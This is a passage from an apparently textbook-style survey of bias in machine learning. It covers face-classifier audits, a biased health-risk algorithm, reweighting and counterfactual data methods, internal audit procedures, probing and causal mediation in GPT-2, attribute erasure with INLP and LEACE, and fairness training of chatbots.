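| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but accounted for more than 60% of each system's errors. Overall accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 94%, showed none of this disparity, and separate figures for sex and for skin type would have shown only part of it. For example, Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker faces, but nearly all of the misclassified faces belonged to women.

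Buolamwini and Gebru had only the outputs, so they could not establish the cause directly. They did check whether lower-quality African photographs could explain the difference in error rates. The photographs from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, but the South African ones were of high resolution and consistent quality, and included both lighter and darker faces. On these alone, Microsoft's software classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly but misclassified 24% of darker-skinned women, so photo quality could not explain the whole difference. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that darker skin was correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which none of the companies had described.

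Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* to find out whether publicly naming companies made them improve their products. The three companies had received the original results in December 2017, about two months before the press named them. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, and overall error fell by 6 to 8 points, so the companies did not have to give up accuracy for fairness. Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos, had not been part of the original audit. In August 2018, Amazon's software misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

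This looks like good evidence that publicly naming companies gets them to improve their software, but nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so both may have improved over the same period from an even worse start. The cause of the original errors is also partly uncertain. IBM and Microsoft emphasized training data when they announced their updates, which fits Buolamwini and Gebru's suspicion, but outsiders couldn't separate the effect of new photographs from that of other changes to training.

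Companies' own figures also needed careful reading. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, but it had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. Progress at labelling sex did not extend to every use of face analysis. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs, most of the industry's, on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

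The damage to reputation was considerable. The New York Times covered the study under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", and an ACLU letter from shareholders cited it in asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not allow police use until Congress regulated the technology. These decisions followed mass protests over racial equality, so the audit was only partly responsible for them.

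### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one of the most widely used examples of this software, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

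Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Medical measurements also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To see how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the exchange until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

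The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues point to possible reasons for the lower spending, including barriers such as transport and work, and distrust or discrimination in the clinic.

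An auditor who compared the scores only with the outcome the software was trained to predict would have found almost nothing wrong. Diagnosing the problem required knowing what that outcome was and having separate evidence of patients' health, but not access to the model's weights.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each level of risk score, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each level. A human check on an automated score may leave most of its bias in place.

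When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper did not name the manufacturer and described it as an industry leader, so it put much less public pressure on the company than *Gender Shades* had put on IBM and Microsoft.

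### Corrections before and during training

Collecting more balanced data was probably the right fix for the face classifiers, as with Suresh and Guttag's smile detector. It would not have fixed the health software, because more records of Black patients would only have helped the software predict their lower costs more precisely. Collecting data can also harm the people it is meant to help. IBM responded to *Gender Shades* by building Diversity in Faces, a dataset of photographs from Flickr users who had not agreed to take part in face recognition research.

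Reweighting leaves the data as they are but makes some examples count for more. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, use an example of ten job applicants, in which the employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. Holistic AI's *Reweighing*, the manual for a software tool based on their method, gives the weight as an expected share divided by an observed one. For sex $s$ and outcome $c$ it is

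$$W(s,c) = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s,c)}$$

The top line is the share of applicants who would have that sex and that outcome if the two were unrelated. The bottom line is the actual share. Half of the ten applicants are men and six of the ten were successful, so the expected share of successful men is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

| Applicants | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Number × weight |
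|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Women accepted | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 |

In the weighted data, three in five men and three in five women succeed. During training, the software multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the example's weight, so a mistake about the rejected man counts as much as mistakes about all three rejected women combined. Because his weight is so large and there are so few examples, any oddity in his application also strongly influences the model.

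The same ten applicants show how reweighting can fail. All four applicants for board jobs were successful, and three of them were men. All three applicants for education jobs were unsuccessful, and all were women. The other three applied for healthcare jobs, and each had a different level of education. A network given job type and education but not sex can therefore reproduce all ten decisions exactly. Its penalty is then practically zero on every example, so multiplying it by a weight makes practically no difference, and the network still accepts four men and two women.

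Large networks can often fit their entire training set. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that importance weighting affects such networks early in training, but that the effect shrinks with repeated passes through the data. Penalizing large weights in the network restored some of the effect. Byrd and Lipton considered this remedy unsatisfactory because engineers have no principled way to choose a penalty that produces the correction they want.

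Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early benefit more closely in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of the others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, and the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model, they showed that if common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to tell the rare ones apart as the common ones, or roughly three times as long when $R$ = 10. Suitable weights remove this delay. The model eventually reaches the same solution with or without them, but an engineer can keep the benefit by stopping training early. These experiments weighted rare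 classes rather than combinations of sex and outcome, but in both cases weights have no effect on an example that the network already fits perfectly, because its penalty is zero.

Another method adds a copy of every example with the protected attribute swapped and the outcome unchanged. The ten applicants become twenty, and six of the ten men and six of the ten women are now successful, so sex no longer helps the network predict the outcome. However, each copy keeps the original's other details. The three women who applied for education jobs are still unsuccessful, as are their male copies, and a network that has learned to reject applicants for education jobs still rejects these women.

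Swapping also requires someone to list what to swap. Amazon could have turned "women's chess club" into "men's chess club", but a women's college has no obvious male counterpart, and the swap would have left "executed" unchanged. Where groups do differ, as in much of medicine, the swapped copies may describe nonsense, such as a pregnant man.

Kamiran and Calders also tried changing some of the outcomes, which they call massaging. A program ranks the applicants, then marks some borderline women as accepted and some borderline men as rejected. In their experiments, massaging and a form of resampling that concentrates on borderline cases reduced discrimination effectively with little loss of accuracy. Massaging avoids the weakness of reweighting because a network that fits its training data perfectly will also learn the altered outcomes. But the altered outcomes are guesses about which past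 decisions were wrong, so if the records were accurate, massaging makes them less accurate.

Fixing the health software required a different target. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only what each predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model rated most at risk. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The patients picked by the chronic-conditions model accounted for somewhat less of all spending than those picked by the cost model, 12.1% compared with 16.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can fix this kind of bias with better labels, without new statistical techniques to break the link between predictions and race.

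Changing the target fails when every available record is biased in a similar way, as past hiring decisions and supervisors' ratings may be. Even a count of chronic conditions may understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because it depends partly on doctors having diagnosed those conditions.

### The company's own audit

Developers had made the decisions behind these faults before releasing their systems, and a company's own staff were well placed to question those decisions. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them Google employees, proposed an audit procedure with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Its methods come from aerospace, medicine and finance. The paper illustrates the process with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen reports of child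 abuse.

During scoping, the auditors work out what the product is for and whom it might harm. The harm can range from annoying customers with a faulty smile detector to breaking up a family or leaving a child in danger with a faulty abuse screen. The product team supplies its requirements and a statement of the principles it has agreed to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, with help from outside specialists and members of marginalised groups, who may notice assumptions the developers missed.

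Mapping produces a chart of everyone involved in the system and a report based on interviews with them. Engineers may each make a sensible choice without seeing the combined effect, so the interviewers look for values and assumptions hidden in the chosen measures of success. An interviewer at the health software's manufacturer might have asked why the software was predicting cost. The auditors also begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a list of ways the product could fail and the consequences of each. For the photo booth, the list includes customers with autism and people whose culture discourages smiling in formal pictures.

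At the artifact collection stage, the auditors use a checklist to find out which records of the development process exist and which someone still has to write. Two are especially useful for finding bias. A datasheet describes how the training data were collected and whom they cover, and a model card gives the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that 78% of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger.

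The auditors then focus their tests on the failures identified in the earlier stages. They give the system inputs chosen to make it fail, including cases that combine attributes, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with sex and skin type. They record the results and draw up a risk chart that ranks each possible failure as high, medium or low by likelihood and severity.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare these results with the company's principles and update the failure analysis. They and the engineers then write a plan for reducing the risks. All the documents go into a design history file, which should let a later reader reconstruct the key decisions. A summary report draws on this file. The photo booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with its automatic trigger switched off by default. The company might delay or cancel the abuse screen. Raji and colleagues do not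 specify how close the error rates for different groups must be for a product to be acceptable, but they suggest that companies could set thresholds, as safety engineers do.

Because both clients are invented, the paper does not demonstrate that the procedure finds bias in a real product.

A company that audits itself has reasons not to search thoroughly for faults or publish those it finds. Its auditors depend on it for their jobs, and a documented fault could embarrass it or help someone sue. Amazon, for example, noticed by 2015 that its recruiting tool was biased, tried to correct it and eventually ended the project, which is roughly what a good internal audit should achieve. But the public found out in 2018 only because people who knew about the project talked to a reporter.

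Raji and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit, and that audits could become reputation management. Part of their answer is a fixed procedure, which makes it easier to see when auditors have skipped a step. They also ask auditors to be mindful of their own and their employer's biases. They add that the documents can support later checks by outsiders, and that internal audits have long helped control risks in industries such as aviation, food and pharmaceuticals.

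The appeal to auditors' self-awareness is weak because the problem is incentives. The record of other industries is stronger evidence, but it comes largely from places where the law supports auditors. US law requires medical device makers to keep their design process open to audit. Raji and colleagues describe internal audits as only one part of a broader system of checks in such industries. Software companies in 2020 faced few comparable duties, and none of the five stages requires a company to show its design history file to outsiders.

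## Testing whether a network uses a protected attribute, and erasing it, 2018 to 2023

An attribute such as sex can be readable in a network's activations without affecting its decisions. For example, a unit might output 1 for women and 0 for men while every weight leading out of it is zero. Anyone could read sex from that unit, but it would have no effect on the network's decisions.

From about 2018, researchers tried to test whether a network used a protected attribute by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. Others tried to erase the attribute so that later layers could not use it.

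### Probes and the controls they need

A linear probe is the simplest way to read an attribute. The auditor runs a few hundred labelled texts through the network, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\Pr(\text{woman} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels as closely as possible. The vector $w$ gives a direction in the space of activations. The auditor then tests the probe on texts that played no part in the fitting.

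A probe's high accuracy can mislead, because a layer may have thousands of units, giving the probe thousands of weights with which to memorise labels. One control is to give each word an arbitrary label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Only the accuracy on the real attribute minus the accuracy on the arbitrary labels, a difference known as selectivity, is evidence about the network.

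Another control is how the auditor splits the data. If "He is a doctor" is in the training set and "She is a doctor" is in the test set, the probe has already been trained on most of the test sentence. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) kept all sentences with the same context on the same side of the split. A random split would have made little difference to their results, because they had paired every gendered word with every context. Ordinary text lacks this pairing, so a random split could affect results more.

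Even a well-controlled probe establishes only a correlation. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, add that it is hard to distinguish what the network learned from what the probe learned during its own training.

### What a failed probe is worth

In Casper and colleagues' sycophancy example, a failed probe was reassuring evidence about the model. Hai and Li worked out when it is safe to treat a failed probe as reassuring.

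They tested six open language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, for gender, race, religion and age. They measured the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random text from one group higher than a random text from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences contained one, the AUC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

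Most of the drop is simple arithmetic. Suppose the probe recognises every marker perfectly and has to guess when there is none. If a share $\alpha$ of the texts is marked, both texts in a random pair are unmarked with probability $(1-\alpha)^2$. The probe gets half of those pairs right by luck and all the others right by recognition, so

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ this is 0.755. The real probes did slightly worse because they had to learn from a small sample.

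With few enough marked texts, the result is indistinguishable from chance. For clearly separated groups, even the best possible probe has only an even chance of a statistically significant result when the marked share is

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test texts. That is 5.5% for 300 texts and 9.5% for 100. In simulations, probes trained on real samples needed a share two to two and a half times the theoretical minimum. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result below the threshold as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". An auditor who probes a hundred CVs, few of which mention anything connected with religion, has learned almost nothing about religion.

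A more complex probe seldom helps. Across 72 comparisons at these sample sizes, a small neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 only four times, and another non-linear method never did. A more flexible probe cannot recover information that the texts don't contain, and it can memorise more easily.

Texts without explicit markers may still contain stereotypes. Hai and Li applied the probe they had trained on "man" and "woman" to 160 sentences about professions that mentioned nobody's gender. It separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. Counting explicit markers therefore understates how much an auditor's texts reveal. A perfect score on marked pairs is also a poor basis for comparing models, since all six achieved it and any competent language model has to recognise the word "woman".

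### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

Concept activation vectors represent a concept as a direction in a network's activations, so that researchers can test whether the concept affects the network's output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced them for image classifiers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters when a network classifies a picture as showing a doctor.

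The auditor collects pictures of women and a second set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at layer $l$. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the women. For any picture $x$, let $f_l(x)$ be its activations and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$, here "doctor". The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

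$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

$S$ measures how fast the "doctor" score rises as the activations move slightly in the direction $v$, towards "woman". If the gradient is (0.5, −2) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $S$ = 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3, so the move lowers the score. The method reports the share of doctor pictures for which $S$ is positive. Since any direction will give some figure, the auditor repeats the calculation with vectors built from random sets of pictures and keeps only results that differ clearly from the random ones.

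Unlike a probe, this method accounts for what the later layers do with the information. But its summary counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a concept that barely changes the score can look as important as one that dominates it. The vector also depends on the pictures used to find it, so if most of the women were photographed indoors, it will mix "woman" with "indoors". The derivative measures the effect of a very small change, while the difference between a picture of a man and one of a woman may be large.

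### Swapping activations between runs

Vig and colleagues used larger changes. They borrowed causal mediation analysis from medicine, where it can separate a drug's direct effect from the effect of the aspirin that patients take for the headaches the drug causes. In a network, the part under study takes the place of the aspirin.

Their main subject was GPT-2, a family of language models. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 put the probability of "he" at 3.1% and of "she" at 22.4%. Their measure of bias, $y$, is the first divided by the second, or 0.14, where 1 would be neutral. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ was 13.1. The total effect of the change is

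$$\text{TE} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

To find out how much of this passes through one neuron, the researchers ran the model on the "man" sentence and recorded the neuron's activation at that word. They then ran the "nurse" sentence, overwrote the neuron's activation with the recorded value and let the model finish. The neuron's indirect effect is the resulting change in $y$. For the direct effect they did the reverse, running the "man" sentence while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. With $z$ for the neuron's activation:

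$$\text{Indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{Direct} = \frac{y(\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

They did this for 169 professions in 17 sentence patterns and averaged the results. In the smallest standard GPT-2, with 117 million weights, swapping about 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as swapping all of them. More than half of those neurons were in the word vectors and the first layer. Many of the others reduced the effect.

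The researchers also studied attention heads, the components that control how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They replaced "she" with "he", recorded each head's attention weights from the pronoun, and copied those weights into the run on the original sentence. Copying the weights for ten of the model's 144 heads had the same effect as copying them for all 144. The first six heads selected in the search for this subset were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. One of the most influential heads linked the pronoun to the person the stereotype suggested, and another linked it to the other person.

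Testing one component at a time would have worked for the heads, whose separate effects added up to roughly their joint effect. But the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, while swapping them all at once gave 112.3, so an auditor who tested each neuron alone might wrongly conclude that none mattered much.

A version of GPT-2 with random weights showed almost no effect, so the effect came from training. It is less clear how much of the effect is bias. The swap locates the parts of the model that carry gender from a noun to a pronoun, whether the gender comes from a stereotype or from the word's meaning, as when the model correctly follows "The man said that" with "he". Disabling those parts could leave the model unable to match "he" to a man. The effects correlated only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.45, with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is. Two other models that predict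 the next word gave similar results for attention heads. For BERT, which fills in missing words, whether the concentration appeared depended on how the researchers scored the candidate phrases.

### How a representation of gender forms

*Taking a Step Back* (Van der Wal, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, examines how gender information becomes so concentrated during training. Van der Wal mainly studied a small LSTM, an older type of language model, trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. Van der Wal saved copies of the model throughout training, most of them early on, when it changed fastest, and used a linear classifier on each copy's word vectors to distinguish male from female words, with 82 pairs such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter".

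The classifier's accuracy reached about 85% by the end of the first pass through the data and settled at about 93% after three. Van der Wal divides the process into three phases. During formation, roughly the first 30% of the first pass, the unit that best separated the genders kept changing. During consolidation, one unit became the permanent "gender unit" and the model gradually rearranged its word vectors around it. During specialisation, from about the third pass, this pattern strengthened. In the end, that single unit classified words with about 90% accuracy, almost as well as the full vector.

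These words are male or female by definition, so the experiment traces how the model learned gender itself, which stereotypes about occupations can then build on. The concentration of gender information in a few units helps explain why editing word vectors can reduce bias later in the model. Van der Wal found similar localisation in Transformers, the design behind current language models. The model also encoded female and male gender differently, so a correction that treats them as mirror images may introduce a new bias, according to the thesis.

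Deleting the gender unit would not have removed all the gender information, because a classifier could still recover part of it from the other units.

### Adversarial training and repeated projection

One way to remove an attribute is to train the network against an opponent. An encoder turns the input into activations $h$, a classifier $c$ predicts the outcome $y$ from them, and an adversary $a$ tries to predict the protected attribute $z$. The encoder and classifier minimise

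$$J(c(h), y) - \lambda\, J(a(h), z)$$

while the adversary minimises $J(a(h), z)$. The minus sign rewards the encoder for activations that defeat the adversary, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts against accuracy.

Adversarial training often removes less of the attribute than it appears to. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that even when the adversary did no better than chance, a new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the finished activations, could often recover the attribute. The encoder had learned to defeat only the adversary it was trained against. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) add that adversarial training is notoriously hard to get right and needs a main task to train on, which makes it unsuitable for ready-made word vectors.

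Their own method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works on a network that has already been trained. They fit a linear classifier to predict the attribute and remove the direction $w$ that it uses:

$$P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{w^\top w}$$

Multiplying activations by $P$ sets their component along $w$ to zero, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues' neutralise step did with the gender direction. But INLP learns the direction from data. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, removes that classifier's direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

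On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds of removing learned directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%. After the removal, the vectors also grouped by gender far less than those Gonen and Goldberg had examined.

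Ravfogel and colleagues then tried INLP on 393,423 short biographies from the web, using BERT's activations to predict each person's profession. For each of 28 professions, they compared how often the classifier correctly recognised women and men, such as female and male nurses. They measured bias as the root mean square of these gaps. INLP reduced it from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They had allowed up to 300 rounds, each of which removes one of BERT's 768 dimensions.

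### Equal averages and LEACE

Ravfogel and colleagues took the many rounds as a sign that gender occupies dozens or hundreds of directions. But *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activations, so removing one direction is enough for an attribute with two values.

A linear probe's average score for a group is $w$ times the group's average activations, plus $b$. If the groups have the same average activations, they also have the same average score, whatever $w$ is. The usual penalties for wrong answers are convex, so varying a score around its average can never reduce the average penalty. The probe would therefore do at least as well by giving everyone that average score, which contains no information about the group. But if the groups' average activations differ, a probe can lower its penalty by putting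 a little weight on the difference.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For two groups its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\; \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the components vary together. The edit moves each point along $\delta$, and the fraction determines how far. Because of $\Sigma$, it can use the other components to work out how much of a point's position along $\delta$ has nothing to do with the group.

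Four points from the paper can illustrate this, with each point representing an applicant. The first number in each point is 1 for an experienced applicant and −1 for an inexperienced one. The second number is the first plus 1 for a woman, or the first minus 1 for a man.

| Applicant | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced woman | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
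| Experienced man | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Inexperienced woman | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Inexperienced man | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The women average (0, 1) and the men (0, −1), so $\delta$ is (0, 2). A classifier can identify sex perfectly by subtracting the first number from the second, and INLP removes the direction it uses, (−1, 1). The averages differ along $\delta$ instead, so after round 1 the women still average 0.5 on each number and the men −0.5. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes everything, including experience.

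*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses mean projection, which removes the component along $\delta$ itself. On word vectors, this single step blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' neighbours less. In the example, mean projection keeps the information about experience in the first number but erases the second number. LEACE uses the first number to restore the part of the second that reflects experience, so its change is half as large.

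After LEACE was applied to the BERT biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Engineers later used affine edits, the family that includes LEACE, on language models that screen job applicants.

Erasure can also test whether a network uses an attribute. Researchers remove the attribute, run the later layers, and see whether the output changes. The test is reliable only if the erasure removes little else. When researchers erased parts of speech from BERT one layer at a time, INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. INLP removed so much that it was unclear how much of its effect came from losing parts of speech. A sensible control is to erase the same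 number of random directions. In the language model LLaMA 7B, doing this at every layer left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte, while erasing parts of speech with LEACE raised it to 1.73. A cruder method raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated the model's dependence on parts of speech.

### What survives erasure, and what it damages

The guarantee is about averages, and groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose that along some direction every man is at 0, a third of the women are at 2 and the rest are at −1. Both groups average 0, so the condition holds. Yet the non-linear rule "anyone not at 0 is a woman" classifies everyone correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score retains some information. In this example, a random man scores higher than a random woman two times in three. An employer who selected everyone above 1 would choose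 a third of the women and none of the men.

Non-linear traces of an attribute also remained in practice. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy on the GloVe vectors, a network with one hidden layer still identified a word's gender leaning with 85% accuracy, although another non-linear classifier did no better than chance. The later layers of a deep network are non-linear too, so they may still be able to use an attribute that has been linearly erased at an earlier layer. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with small neural networks and projects along their gradients. But *LEACE* reports that earlier erasers built to block one kind of non-linear classifier worked poorly against others, and conjectures that no edit can block all of them without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

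Equal averages overall can also hide differences within a profession. Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, with the numbers reversed for 100 men, and that their average positions along some direction after erasure are:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Men | −1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

A probe trained on everybody finds no usable difference between women and men, but among the nurses alone, or the surgeons alone, women are 1.2 higher than men. Differences of this kind may explain why, in *LEACE*, training a new profession classifier on the erased BERT activations brought the gap between men and women back up from 0.084 to 0.158, while accuracy rose slightly, to 78.1%. A company that erases gender and then retrains the final layer could lose most of the benefit. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem and trained each INLP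 classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

Proxies also remain after INLP. The correlation between professions' original bias and their score on Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour measure fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Erasure also removes real differences between groups. Once the averages are equal, every linear score has the same average for men and women, even if it measures something relevant to the job. For example, if a larger share of the women than of the men applying to a hospital have nursing qualifications, a linear score for those qualifications will still have the same average for both groups. This is close to demographic parity, and like demographic parity it conflicts with equalised odds when the groups' base rates differ.

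Erasing a protected attribute can make a network less accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network to tell happy tweets from sad ones and varied how closely mood was tied to the writer's dialect, African American or Standard American English. When the two were unrelated, INLP reduced accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, while the gap between the two groups of writers narrowed from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy had come from using dialect as a shortcut, which INLP was meant to prevent. But 67% is well below the 76% the network had reached when dialect was unrelated to mood, so INLP had probably removed information about mood too.

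## What fairness training left inside chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Most chatbot developers trained their models to give fairer answers rather than trying to erase protected attributes from the models' activations. This training made openly prejudiced answers much rarer, but researchers found that the same models could still link groups to stereotypes when prompted indirectly.

### How developers train chatbots to avoid biased answers

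A base model, which has only learned to predict the next word, will continue a racist text with more racism if that is the likeliest continuation. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, a step known as instruction tuning. Then people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a reward $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

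Finally, the developers adjust the model's weights so that its answers earn higher rewards. If raters mark down answers that insult a group, the model learns to avoid such answers. But the reward depends only on the text of the answer, and the training covers only the kinds of prompt that the developers included. The procedure does not require the model to lose the associations it learned from web text.

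Fairness training changes what models write. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024). Nearly all the base models wrote completions that favoured the "we" group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

### Written instructions in simple decisions

An early study suggested that a sentence or two in the prompt could remove much of the remaining bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or make a job offer. Each prompt described a person in a paragraph, and "yes" was always the better outcome for them. Combining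 the 70 decisions with nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts. Another version replaced the race and gender labels with a name.

The researchers converted the probability of "yes", $p$, into log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its log odds and those of a white man aged 60. If he had a 50% chance of "yes", a group that scored 1 would have a 73% chance.

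Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other race over white people. It disfavoured people over 60. When names suggested race and gender instead of explicit labels, the effects of both were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Tamkin and colleagues speculate that training meant to counter racism and sexism had overgeneralised and created the race and gender biases.

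The researchers then added instructions to the end of the prompt. One stated that the law forbids discrimination, and another told the model to decide as if all protected characteristics had been removed from the profile. Each instruction brought the average score down to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92. This correlation matters because a model could also score zero by answering "yes" to everybody.

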